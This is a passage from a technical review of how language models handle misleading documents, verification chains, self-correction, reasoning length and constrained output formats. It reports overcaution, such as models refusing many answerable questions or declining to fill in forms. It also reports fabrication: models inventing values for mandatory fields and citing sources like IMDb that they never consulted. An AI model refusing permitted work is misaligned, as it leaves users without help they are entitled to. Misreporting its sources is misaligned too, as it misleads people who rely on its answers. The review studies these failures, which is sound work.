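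The other version uses a separate model to judge whether any passage contradicts the remembered answer. It lost 31% of the correct answers instead of half and was almost as good at blocking misleading ones. To find the cause of the remaining loss, Setiawan replaced Llama's remembered answer on Natural Questions with the correct one. The share of correct answers lost on good passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while answers to misleading questions stayed at about 7%. Most of that loss therefore came from unreliable memory. The replacement only helps diagnose the problem, because a system that already had the correct answer wouldn't need the passages.

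### False statements and larger models

A larger model stores more facts, but it may still repeat a false statement from its prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time even on the third of questions about the best-known subjects, where they were most likely to have learned the correct answer. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, followed it 72% of the time on those questions.

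The prompt's wording strongly affected whether the models relied on the supplied document or their own knowledge. When the prompt began "Based ONLY on document", they followed the false sentence in the document nearly every time. With "Use your own knowledge", they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Showing a model its own earlier answer before the false sentence also helped a little, but Claude still switched to the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 84.0% of the time.

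These experiments didn't give the models the option to abstain, so they don't show how GRAB-RAG's rule would affect GPT-5.5. The scoring searched each reply for the names, so it may have counted replies that mentioned the false name only to reject it. Even so, the results give no reason to expect a larger model to question a plausible passage without being asked.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only on questions that each model could answer correctly without any passage. A false passage made the models switch to the wrong answer in 75.4% of cases, even though every question included the option "Insufficient information".

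Adding a correct passage lowered the rate at which the models chose the false answer to 21.0%. The rate was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. A developer who trusts some sources more than others could therefore try putting the trusted ones first, though the test required single-letter replies and the results may not hold for longer answers.

### Flaws that careful reading can find

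Some passages are true but answer a slightly different question. For example, Wang and colleagues asked models about California's minimum wage in January 2015 and supplied a passage with the correct figure for January 2016. The passage should fail a test of sufficiency because it covers the wrong year. The models still switched to the figure for the wrong year, place or person in 29.3% of cases. This almost never happened when the right passage was also present.

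When asked directly whether such a passage applied to the question, the models correctly said no only 62.4% of the time. They still chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions where they correctly said no. Instructing the models to use only applicable passages, and to abstain otherwise, cut these errors by about half, mainly because the models abstained more. The instruction also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was available, much like the abstention rule in GRAB-RAG.

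*RefusalBench* tests a wider range of flaws, all of which a reader could find in the text or the question. It rewrites answerable examples to add six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail and requests for an opinion. The prompt gives models a separate refusal code for each kind. With a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, choosing the right code for 73.0% of the questions it should have refused. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%.

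The models often labeled other problems as "missing information", especially ambiguity and the wrong level of detail. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but this may reflect caution more than skill, because it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Those answerable questions contained mild flaws that a careful reader could resolve, so its refusal rate on ordinary questions would probably be lower.

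The same trade-off appears when passages contradict each other. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and abstained, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. But Claude also abstained on 25.9% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

### When documents make a model less cautious

GRAB-RAG's small models nearly always abstained when evidence was missing, but larger models in experiments by Joren and colleagues often didn't. Adding search results lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions from 84.1% to 52% of questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is welcome because the search results contained many of the answers. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the results were insufficient, possibly because any related text made them more confident.

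Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would also lose correct answers, since the models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Many of the answers came from training, and some questions had only two or three possible replies. Whether a developer should keep these answers depends on the system's purpose. They are useful in a general assistant but count as unsupported, even when true, in a library assistant that must answer only from the catalogue.

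Joren and colleagues built a filter for the first kind of system. One model classifies the context as sufficient or insufficient, the answering model rates its own confidence, and a simple statistical model uses both results to decide whether to release the answer. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of released answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, though it made no difference for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue. A separate sufficiency check is practical, since Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

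### Making the model follow the text

Sometimes the supplied passage is right and what the model learned in training is out of date. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, a 2022 OpenAI model still answered "Jack Dorsey" when given a passage that named Musk as chief executive. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this by presenting the passage as somebody's opinion. The prompt becomes `Bob said, "Elon Musk is the owner and CEO of Twitter." Who is the CEO of Twitter in Bob's opinion?` The model can't answer a question about Bob's opinion from what it learned about Twitter in training.

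To test this, the researchers replaced correct answers in passages with wrong ones, using only questions that the model could answer from memory. If $p_o$ is the share of replies containing the original answer and $p_s$ the share containing the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}.$$

With a plain prompt, 32.1% of the replies contained the original answer and 59.0% contained the substitute, so the original answer made up 35.2% of the two combined. Adding "based on the given text" lowered that share to 16.6%, the opinion wording lowered it to 11.0%, and the opinion wording together with an instruction lowered it to 9.1%.

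Worked examples had an even larger effect. When the examples also contained altered passages, the ratio fell to 7.0% with the plain wording and 3.0% with the opinion wording and instruction. Examples with unaltered passages raised the ratio to 53.3% with the plain wording, because the model could answer them from memory without using the passage.

The opinion wording also helped when the documents lacked the answer. On recent news questions of this kind, the model correctly abstained 30.6% of the time with the plain prompt. With the opinion wording and an instruction, it abstained 87.8% of the time and still got every answerable question right. However, the test had only 113 questions, and Llama 2 7B improved only from 14.3% to 36.7%. The opinion wording didn't improve abstention in OpenAI's smaller models.

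Zhou and colleagues counted "Bosco" as a success when an altered passage said that Bosco, not Lady Gaga, headlined the 2017 Super Bowl show. GRAB-RAG would count the same reply as a failure because the two tests make different assumptions about the documents. Zhou and colleagues state that their method assumes the documents are reliable. The method suits a library that keeps its own catalogue, where a corrected entry should override what the model learned in training. If the passages come from the open web, the same wording would make the model more likely to repeat false claims. The newer models that Jeripity Venkata tested already follow a single passage almost every time, so the opinion wording may now make little difference.

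## Splitting the work into a chain of prompts

With a single prompt, a model has to recall the facts, judge them and write the answer in one pass. A prompt chain splits the job into several calls, and a program passes the output of each call to the next. GRAB-RAG used a short chain to compare an answer with the model's memory, and it lost many correct answers because the memory was often wrong. Most chains for reducing unsupported answers also check a model against itself, so their value depends on what each extra call adds.

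### Checking a draft with separate questions

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, have the model question its own draft. In one example, the user asks for some politicians born in New York City, a request that ChatGPT got partly wrong. The chain has four steps:

1. The model drafts a list, which starts with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
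2. A second prompt contains the request and the draft, and asks for questions that would check it. The model writes "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and similar questions for the other names.
3. The program sends these questions to the model without the draft. The model answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. A last prompt contains the draft and the new answers, and the model rewrites the list. Clinton and Bloomberg disappear, and the new list starts with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

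The model could therefore recall where Clinton was born, but it didn't use this when it wrote the list.

Hiding the draft in step 3 matters because a language model tends to write text consistent with what is already in its prompt. If the prompt lists Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked for her birthplace, and the check repeats the error it should catch. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this with several versions of the chain. One wrote the questions and answers in a single prompt that included the draft. Another left out the draft but answered all the questions together. The "factored" version gave each question its own prompt, so that a wrong answer to one couldn't influence the others. For biographies, they also tried a factored version with extra prompts that compared each answer with the draft before revising it.

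| Version | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Share of names right | Biographies: FActScore | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Draft in view | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Draft hidden, questions together | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | – | – |
| Draft hidden, questions separate | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Same, with comparison prompts | – | – | – | 71.4 | 12.3 |

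*Results for Llama 65B. The lists name people of a given profession born in a given city.*

These results are dated. They come from Llama 65B, a base model from Meta that needed worked examples in every prompt. Hiding the draft helped on both tasks, but most of the reduction in wrong names came from the checking itself.

Over the 56 list questions, the version that answered the questions together cut wrong names from about 165 to 38, but it also cut right names from about 33 to 21. The paper calls this loss of right names relatively small, though it was more than a third. The 21 right names can appear on at most 21 lists, so at least 35 of the 56 lists had none.

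The biographies lost much less. Multiplying the scores by the number of claims suggests that the version with comparison prompts cut unsupported claims from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported claims fell from about 9.3 to 8.8. Without the comparison prompts, supported claims fell to about 7.5. The scores come from an automatic judge and include the errors usual for such judges.

On 418 closed-book questions with answers in several parts, the chain raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and also found more of the correct answers, with recall rising from 0.38 to 0.46. On a harder test that asked for lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, the share of correct names rose from 12% to 22%, but the published counts for this test don't all match the percentages. For one version, the same row lists an average of 0.50 correct names and 0.52 wrong ones, which would be 49% correct, but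 gives the percentage as 21%.

The form of the checking questions also mattered. On the harder lists, 22% of the names were right with questions like "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", compared with 19% with yes/no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with a fact in a yes/no question whether or not it was true, so "Who wrote this book?" is probably a better check than "Did Anne Smith write this book?"

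### What other chains add

Other chains use more reasoning, more answers, criticism or a search instead of the separate questions. The table compares them by the information their extra steps give the model for its final answer.

| Method | What the extra work adds | Model calls | Rounds of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | Intermediate results to build on | 1, but longer | 1 |
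| Sampling $k$ answers and keeping the commonest | How far the answers agree | $k$ | 1 |
| Self-criticism, one round | Another reading of the same answer | 3 | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification with $n$ questions and comparisons | Answers to narrower questions | $2n+3$ | 5 |
| Splitting a claim, with search when unsure | Outside text | Varies with the claim | Several |

Reasoning before the answer helps most when the answer follows from intermediate results, as in a maths problem. It is less reliable for recall. When Dhuliawala and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for Llama 2 70B Chat, correct names per list rose from 0.55 to 0.75, but wrong names rose from 3.93 to 8.92. Yet *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su et al., 2025) found that a similar prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on PopQA from 30.3% to 35.1%. PopQA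 asks short questions about single facts, which leave less room for extra wrong claims than an open-ended list does.

Sampling several answers helps because wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of school maths problems right with one answer and 88.2% when a program took the most common of nine answers. They also had three copies of the model criticise each other's answers over two rounds, which also used nine responses but got only 83.0% right. A program can also abstain when the samples disagree, as Kalai and colleagues did with pairs of answers.

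A search is the only method in the table that can supply a fact the model never learned. Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, combined search with splitting. One of their examples is the claim that Donald Trump has said he loves war, "including with nukes". Asked to reason about the whole claim, the model ignored the nuclear part, invented some speeches and called the claim true. Trump had said he loved war "in a certain way", and his remark about nuclear weapons was about whether Japan should have them. Human fact-checkers rated the claim half true. *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (2024) attributes such mistakes to models comparing the overall meaning of a claim with what they know and overlooking small details.

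Zhang and Gao's prompt has the model split a claim into parts and generate questions about each. After every question, the model's output indicates whether it is confident of the answer. If it is not, the program runs a Google search and adds the top result to the prompt. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, this method scored 53.9 on 200 news claims, measured by F1 averaged over the verdicts true, false and half true. Prompting directly for a verdict scored 48.5, and step-by-step reasoning without a search scored 44.4.

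The search accounted for much of the gain, since the same method without it scored 49.8. The model was confident about 690 of its 934 questions, so the program searched for only about a quarter of them. Searching for all of them added about one point, a difference that could come from just a few claims. For this model and task, the model's stated confidence was therefore a good enough guide to when to search, even though models are poor at following a stated confidence threshold. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 studies of fact-checking with language models, also has as a main conclusion that outside evidence is important.

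### Can a model correct itself?

The main objection to self-checking is that the model that made the error also checks for it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer when it has no outside data, especially in specialist fields such as engineering.

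Huang and colleagues tested self-criticism with three prompts. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again using the review. The last column of the table gives the results when the program had the correct answers and stopped the process as soon as the model reached one.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
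|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, closed-book HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them had used the right answers in this way, which stops the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Without that help, self-correction never raised accuracy in these tests. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 100 or 200 questions, so a two-point drop is only two to four questions. GPT-3.5's large drop on common sense was measured on 1,221 questions and can't be chance. Those questions are multiple choice, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards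 another plausible option. *Are You Sure?* (2023) similarly reports that accuracy drops when a user challenges a model's answer.

A second weakness of the earlier studies was a poor first prompt. On a writing test, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the correction prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved these details into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without any correction, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. A fair test of a chain therefore compares it with a single prompt that contains the same information.

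These experiments don't refute Chain-of-Verification, because the model saw its earlier answer and had to solve the same problem again. Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that a short, separate question can be easier than the original request. Only about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Listing politicians born in Boston means going from a city to people, while the check goes from a person to a birthplace, the order in which a biography gives it. The gap may therefore be smaller when the original question already concerns a single fact. For example, if a reader asks the library's assistant who wrote a certain book, the obvious checking question is the same question.

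Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, express the limit of self-checking as an inequality. Let $c$ be the question, $A$ the right answer, $\hat p$ the trained model and $\hat R$ the final answer of any procedure that only queries this model. Then

$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\;\leq\; I(A;\hat p\mid c),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model does, however many calls the program makes. The inequality covers long reasoning, sampling and every version of Chain-of-Verification without a search.

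Let $K$ stand for the right-hand side, the information that the model holds about the answer. If each of $m$ possible answers is equally likely, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

$$e_{\min}=1-\frac{K+\log 2}{\log m}.$$

For a birthday the model never learned, $K$ is 0 and $m$ is 365, so any chain that always answers will be wrong at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since blind guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. Abstentions count as errors here, but a chain could avoid a false answer by abstaining.

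The theorem allows for gains when the model has learned a fact but fails to use it, as with Clinton's birthplace. Whether self-checking works therefore depends on how many of a system's errors are of this kind. The developer can estimate this by asking the model short questions about its wrong answers.

### Models trained to reason

Telling a reasoning model to think step by step adds little, because it already does so. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that the instruction brought such models only marginal benefits and made them take 20% to 80% longer. Other models improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more.

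Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning reduces closed-book errors. They ran 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, at several reasoning lengths on three sets of factual questions. For most of the models, neither accuracy nor the share of wrong answers improved consistently. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as their reasoning grew more than eightfold. Both models gained 3 to 5 points of accuracy on questions that combine several facts when reasoning effort rose from low to medium, but no more at high effort.

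Most of the change came from how readily the models answered. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined at low effort. Reasoning training had a similar effect on AbstentionBench, where most models also became readier to answer. xAI's Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it abstained instead of answering correctly.

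The written reasoning shows how this can happen. Asked when a researcher received an honour, gpt-oss-20b first wrote "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned sources it could not consult, such as the man's CV, and ended up "fairly sure" of the same wrong year. A model that reasons for longer in one continuous text always has its first guess in its context. Chain-of-Verification avoids this by hiding the draft.

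More reasoning did help when the model could look up new evidence. On questions that require research, GPT-5 mini's accuracy with a search tool rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as it reasoned for longer, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

These studies don't test Chain-of-Verification on a reasoning model, so they don't show how much it would help one. The gain could be smaller than for Llama 65B, since a reasoning model may already have checked its draft. But the gain could also persist, because a separate prompt hides the first guess from the model, unlike a longer chain of thought. All 14 models are at least a year old.

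### When reasoning makes errors harder to spot

The filters described earlier need a detector that identifies answers likely to be wrong, for example from the probability the model gave them. Visible reasoning can weaken this signal. Cheng and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, where 50 is no better than guessing. On multiple-choice science questions, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered the AUROC of its answer probabilities from 86.0 to 77.4. After reasoning, the model gives a high probability to the answer it reached, even when that answer is wrong.

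In this case the trade is probably still good, because errors fell by about three-quarters. The remaining errors are the ones reasoning failed to correct, so they are probably harder to detect. The trade is worse for obscure facts, where reasoning removes few errors. In one example, a model gave the wrong title for the actor Walter Matthau's first film. When prompted to reason, it cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" that it hadn't consulted, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

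The wider evidence is less clear than the paper suggests. Across eight detectors, four models and several tasks, detection got worse in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. If reasoning had no effect, about half would have got worse by chance. Together, two detectors that compare several sampled answers did better than average, getting worse in 48 and 56 of 96 comparisons. A detector that also asks a model to judge the samples got worse in 68 of 96. Cheng and colleagues tested only open models, and these counts don't measure how large each change was.

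Reasoning can also make a problem easier to detect when it mentions a missing detail, as s1.1's did in the ladder question. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such remarks to stop a model before it guesses. The researchers compiled 102 phrases typical of unanswerable questions, such as "impossible to determine". While the model reasons, a program counts these phrases and divides the count by the length of the text so far. If the result passes a threshold, the program stops the model and can return "I don't know" or ask the user for the missing detail.

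To set the threshold, the developer runs the model on answerable questions and records the highest value for each. With 99 questions, the developer sets the threshold at the 95th lowest value, and a new answerable question then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This guarantee holds only if the new question is similar to those used to set the threshold. The method is also designed for questions with missing information, and it would be less useful for gpt-oss-20b's wrong year, where the doubt faded as the reasoning went on.

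### How errors compound or cancel

The way a program combines the results of its steps determines whether extra steps add errors or remove them. Suppose it splits a claim into five parts, checks each with 90% accuracy, and accepts the claim only if every part passes. If the checks err independently, it accepts a wholly true claim with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. It accepts a claim with one false part only if it misses that part and passes the other four, with probability $0.1\times0.9^4$, or 6.6%. The chain rejects far too many true claims because one wrong check is enough to reject them. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a mistake in the splitting also makes the verdict unreliable, even if every later check is right.

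Deleting the claims that fail a check works differently. Let $p$ be the share of claims in the draft that are true, $s$ the share of true claims that survive the check and $f$ the share of false claims that survive. After deletion, the share of true claims is

$$p'=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

In the list experiment with the hidden draft and the questions answered together, $p$ was 0.17. If we assume the revision only deleted names, $s$ was about 0.64 (0.38 of 0.59) and $f$ about 0.23 (0.68 of 2.95), which gives $p' = 0.36$, as in the table. A second check with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the share of correct names to 0.61, but only 41% of the correct names in the draft would survive. A second check that made exactly the same errors as the first would change nothing. If the first check merely repeated the draft, $s$ and $f$ would both be 1 and $p'$ would equal $p$.

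Independence is a strong assumption for repeated calls to one model, because every answer comes from the same training. In the GPT-3.5 maths results, a majority of nine would have been right about 96% of the time if each answer had independently had a 76.7% chance of being right on every question. The measured figure was 88.2%, because the model got some problems wrong on most attempts. At the extreme, a model that answers the same 77% of questions correctly every time and always gets the rest wrong gains nothing from voting. Closed-book facts are probably closer to that extreme than maths problems, because a misconception from the training text will recur in many samples.

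### Calls and delay

A factored Chain-of-Verification with comparison prompts needs one call for the draft, one to plan the questions, $n$ to answer them, $n$ to compare the answers with the draft, and one for the final version. A biography with 12 checking questions therefore takes 27 calls. The program can make all the answering calls in parallel, and then all the comparison calls, so the user waits for five rounds. If each call takes two seconds, that is 10 seconds instead of 54, although the developer still pays for all 27 calls. Unless the program shows the unchecked draft, the user can't start reading the answer until the last round.

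Answering all the questions in one prompt and leaving out the comparisons reduces the number of calls to four. On the city lists, this shorter version did slightly better than separate prompts, so a developer could reasonably start with it. For answers that contain only one fact, the full chain takes only five calls, but sampling five answers takes the same number and finishes in one round.

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared their chain with a single draft, not with an equal number of sampled answers. The second comparison is worth running before adopting the chain, because a simple vote beat a debate between copies of the same model when both used nine responses.

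## Constraining the form of the answer

A prompt chain passes each output to a program, which needs it in a predictable form. Developers often ask for JSON, a text format in which every value follows a named key, as in `{"author": "Anne Smith"}`. The rules for this form, called a schema, can also affect how often the model invents information. An optional field lets the model abstain, which a mandatory field can prevent.

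### Requesting, enforcing and checking

A developer can request a form in the prompt, enforce it while the model writes, or check it afterwards. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that reads images of documents, gives a typical prompt, which lists the keys and asks for a JSON object with exactly those keys and "empty strings for missing values". The model may still add a comment or leave out a bracket.

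Enforcement makes such mistakes impossible. In grammar-constrained generation, the developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are well formed. Before each token, a program sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero and rescales the rest. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give an equation for this, which in simpler notation is

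$$q(v)=\frac{m(v)\,p(v)}{\sum_{u} m(u)\,p(u)}.$$

Here $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the new one. The factor $m(v)$ is 1 if the grammar permits the token and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all tokens $u$.

Suppose a model filling in a date field gives "null", JSON's empty value, a probability of 0.90, "2" a probability of 0.06 and "1" a probability of 0.04. If the grammar permits only a date, the probability of "null" drops to zero, and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The model will now write a date, and the output won't show that "null" was far more probable. The grammar guarantees that the date has the right number of digits, but not that it is correct.

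The third approach lets the model write freely, then rejects any output that breaks the rules and tries again. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, which promotes a company that sells constrained generation, objects that such loops are slow and expensive and may never succeed. Retrying can also make invented answers more likely. Suppose a model invents a missing date 20% of the time and otherwise leaves the field empty. If the check accepts only dates, allowing up to five attempts raises the chance of an invented date from 20% to 67% ($1-0.8^5$).

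### A date that the source doesn't give

Suppose the library extracts book details from letters. One letter, dated 14 March 2019, reads "We enclose the revised edition of Anne Smith's *The Harbour Wall*." The letter doesn't give the book's publication date.

| Rule for the date field | Possible output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A date is mandatory | `"published": "2019-03-14"` | The catalogue gets the date of the letter |
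| A date or "not stated" | `"published": "not stated"` | A librarian can see that the date is missing |
| A date with a quotation from the letter, or "not stated" | `"published": "2018-05-01", "quote": "published on 1 May 2018"` | The program can't find the quotation and rejects the date |

The second rule permits the right answer but doesn't ensure it, because the model can still give a false date. The third rule catches an invented date if the model also invents the quotation.

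*PhantomFill* (2026) tested mandatory fields by asking models to fill in a form about a customer's support ticket without the conversation transcript. One field required the customer's mood, chosen from a fixed list, and the model invented one in all 20 trials. It inferred from "priority: high, prior contacts: 3" that the customer was "frustrated". In a free-text field for a representative quotation on the same form, the model wrote "no quote available" every time. The problem therefore comes mainly from fields with no permitted value for "unknown", such as a strict date field. When the transcript was present, all four models filled in every required field correctly.

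Explicitly instructing models not to fabricate mostly failed when a field was mandatory, though it worked for Microsoft's phi-4 and Anthropic's Opus. Haiku and Sonnet refused to fill in the form in all 20 trials, replying in ordinary prose, and Opus refused by returning JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Grammar-constrained generation would have blocked both kinds of refusal, because neither fits the schema. A model's good behaviour on one form is also a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Sonnet never made up a customer's words on the ticket form, but it made up the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials on a form about social-media threads.

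*PhantomFill* proposes a simple program that scans the schema before use and flags every mandatory fixed-list field without an "unknown" option. The program would have caught every case in which a model fabricated a value 100% of the time.

Some prompts instead require a value even when the model can't find one. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, has models fill a required text field with a hash sign if they can't find the value, which a program can easily detect. For a field with a fixed list of values, they must use the first one unless the schema sets a default. If a list of languages starts with English and has no default, a model following this rule records English for a book whose language is illegible, and the entry looks the same as one for a book that is actually in English.

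The same problem arises when a model calls a software tool, because a tool call is also a form to fill in. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, removed necessary details from users' requests and found that models tended to invent the missing value instead of withholding the call. Removing these details lowered accuracy more than any other change they made to the requests. In an example from Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, a tool needs a name, a surname and an age, but the user gives only the names, so the model should ask for the age.

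Evaluations of extraction should count invented values separately from missed ones. Two 2026 benchmarks, both called ExtractBench, score these errors differently. The *ExtractBench* (2026) for complex structured extraction counts a hallucination when the model supplies a value that the source lacks, and an omission when the model leaves out a field that the source has a value for. The *ExtractBench* (2026) for enterprise documents credits a correct empty field and penalises an invented value. But when the source does contain a value, it penalises a wrong answer no more than an empty field, so its scoring doesn't discourage guessing on those fields.

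### Do fixed formats lower accuracy?

Developers have also worried that strict formats make models reason less well. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with three ways of producing a fixed format: a provider's JSON mode, an instruction in the prompt, and a second call that converts a free-text answer. On reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally led to lower scores. In one puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time, so the reasoning couldn't help. GRAB-RAG's answer format had the same flaw. On classification tasks, where the answer comes from a fixed list, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

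In one of Tam and colleagues' most dramatic results, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on school maths when the prompt asked for JSON in general and 23% when it specified the keys. This drop may have little to do with reasoning. Their error table lists parsing failures for 60% of Claude's JSON replies on this test, which could explain most of it, although they argue that unreadable output isn't the main cause of such gaps.

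Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied on behalf of .txt, the company in the JSON Schema case study. He found that the free-text and JSON prompts differed greatly. One JSON prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With matching prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better in the enforced format than in free text on all three reasoning tests. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed that Llama did about as well with enforced output as with free text, or better, then ran the same tests on GPT-4o-mini.

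| Model and study | School maths | Last letters | Shuffled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Kurt | 77% → 78% | 73% → 77% | 41% → 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Tam and colleagues | 95% → 92% | 83% → 86% | 83% → 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Castillo, no examples | 94% → 93% | 87% → 87% | 95% → 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Castillo, three examples | 94% → 93% | 92% → 93% | 93% → 66% |

*Accuracy in free text → with an enforced schema.*

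Most of these differences are small. Kurt's four-point gain on last letters amounts to six questions out of 150. The exception is Castillo's 27-point loss on shuffled objects, where the model has to track who holds what after a series of swaps. Without worked examples in the prompt, the loss was five points, so how much a format lowers performance depends on the rest of the prompt, even for the same model and task.

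Lee and colleagues tested ten models on maths, science and logic questions, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. For the six open models, the published averages imply that the request alone lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points and that enforcement brought the loss to about 5.8, so most of the loss came from the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average, with or without enforcement. GPT-5.4 nano also did well when the prompt only requested a format, but enforcement lowered its accuracy by 16 points on average, entirely because of formats other than JSON.

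Models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered in free text and then converted the answer into the required format in a second call. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this in one call, with the model reasoning freely until it writes a trigger token that switches the grammar on. It is uncertain whether either method is needed, because *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

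All these tests use questions that have an answer, so they measure lost accuracy, not invented values. Copying a date from a letter takes little reasoning. For that kind of work, which values are permitted probably matters more than whether the output is JSON.

### Genuine citations that don't support the sentence

For longer answers, a developer can require a citation after every sentence. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE to measure whether such citations support the sentences they follow. The system finds 100-word passages, and the model writes an answer that cites them. A smaller model, $\phi$, then checks the citations, giving $\phi(C,s)=1$ if the passages $C$ together support the sentence $s$, and 0 otherwise.

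Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation $c$ counts as irrelevant if

$$\phi(c,s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C\setminus\{c\},s)=1,$$

which means that the passage can't support the sentence alone and the others support it without help. If the sentence itself lacks full support, none of its citations counts as useful.

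For example, the sentence "*The Harbour Wall* came out in 1987 and won a prize in 1989" might cite one passage for the publication date, one for the prize and one for the price. The first two together support the whole sentence, so its recall is 1. Both count as useful because removing either would leave the sentence only partly supported. The third supports no part of the sentence, so its precision is two-thirds.

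| System | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 73.6 / 72.5 | 20.5 / 20.9 | 51.1 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4 with five passages | 68.5 / 75.6 | 25.9 / 27.0 | 44.0 / 50.1 |
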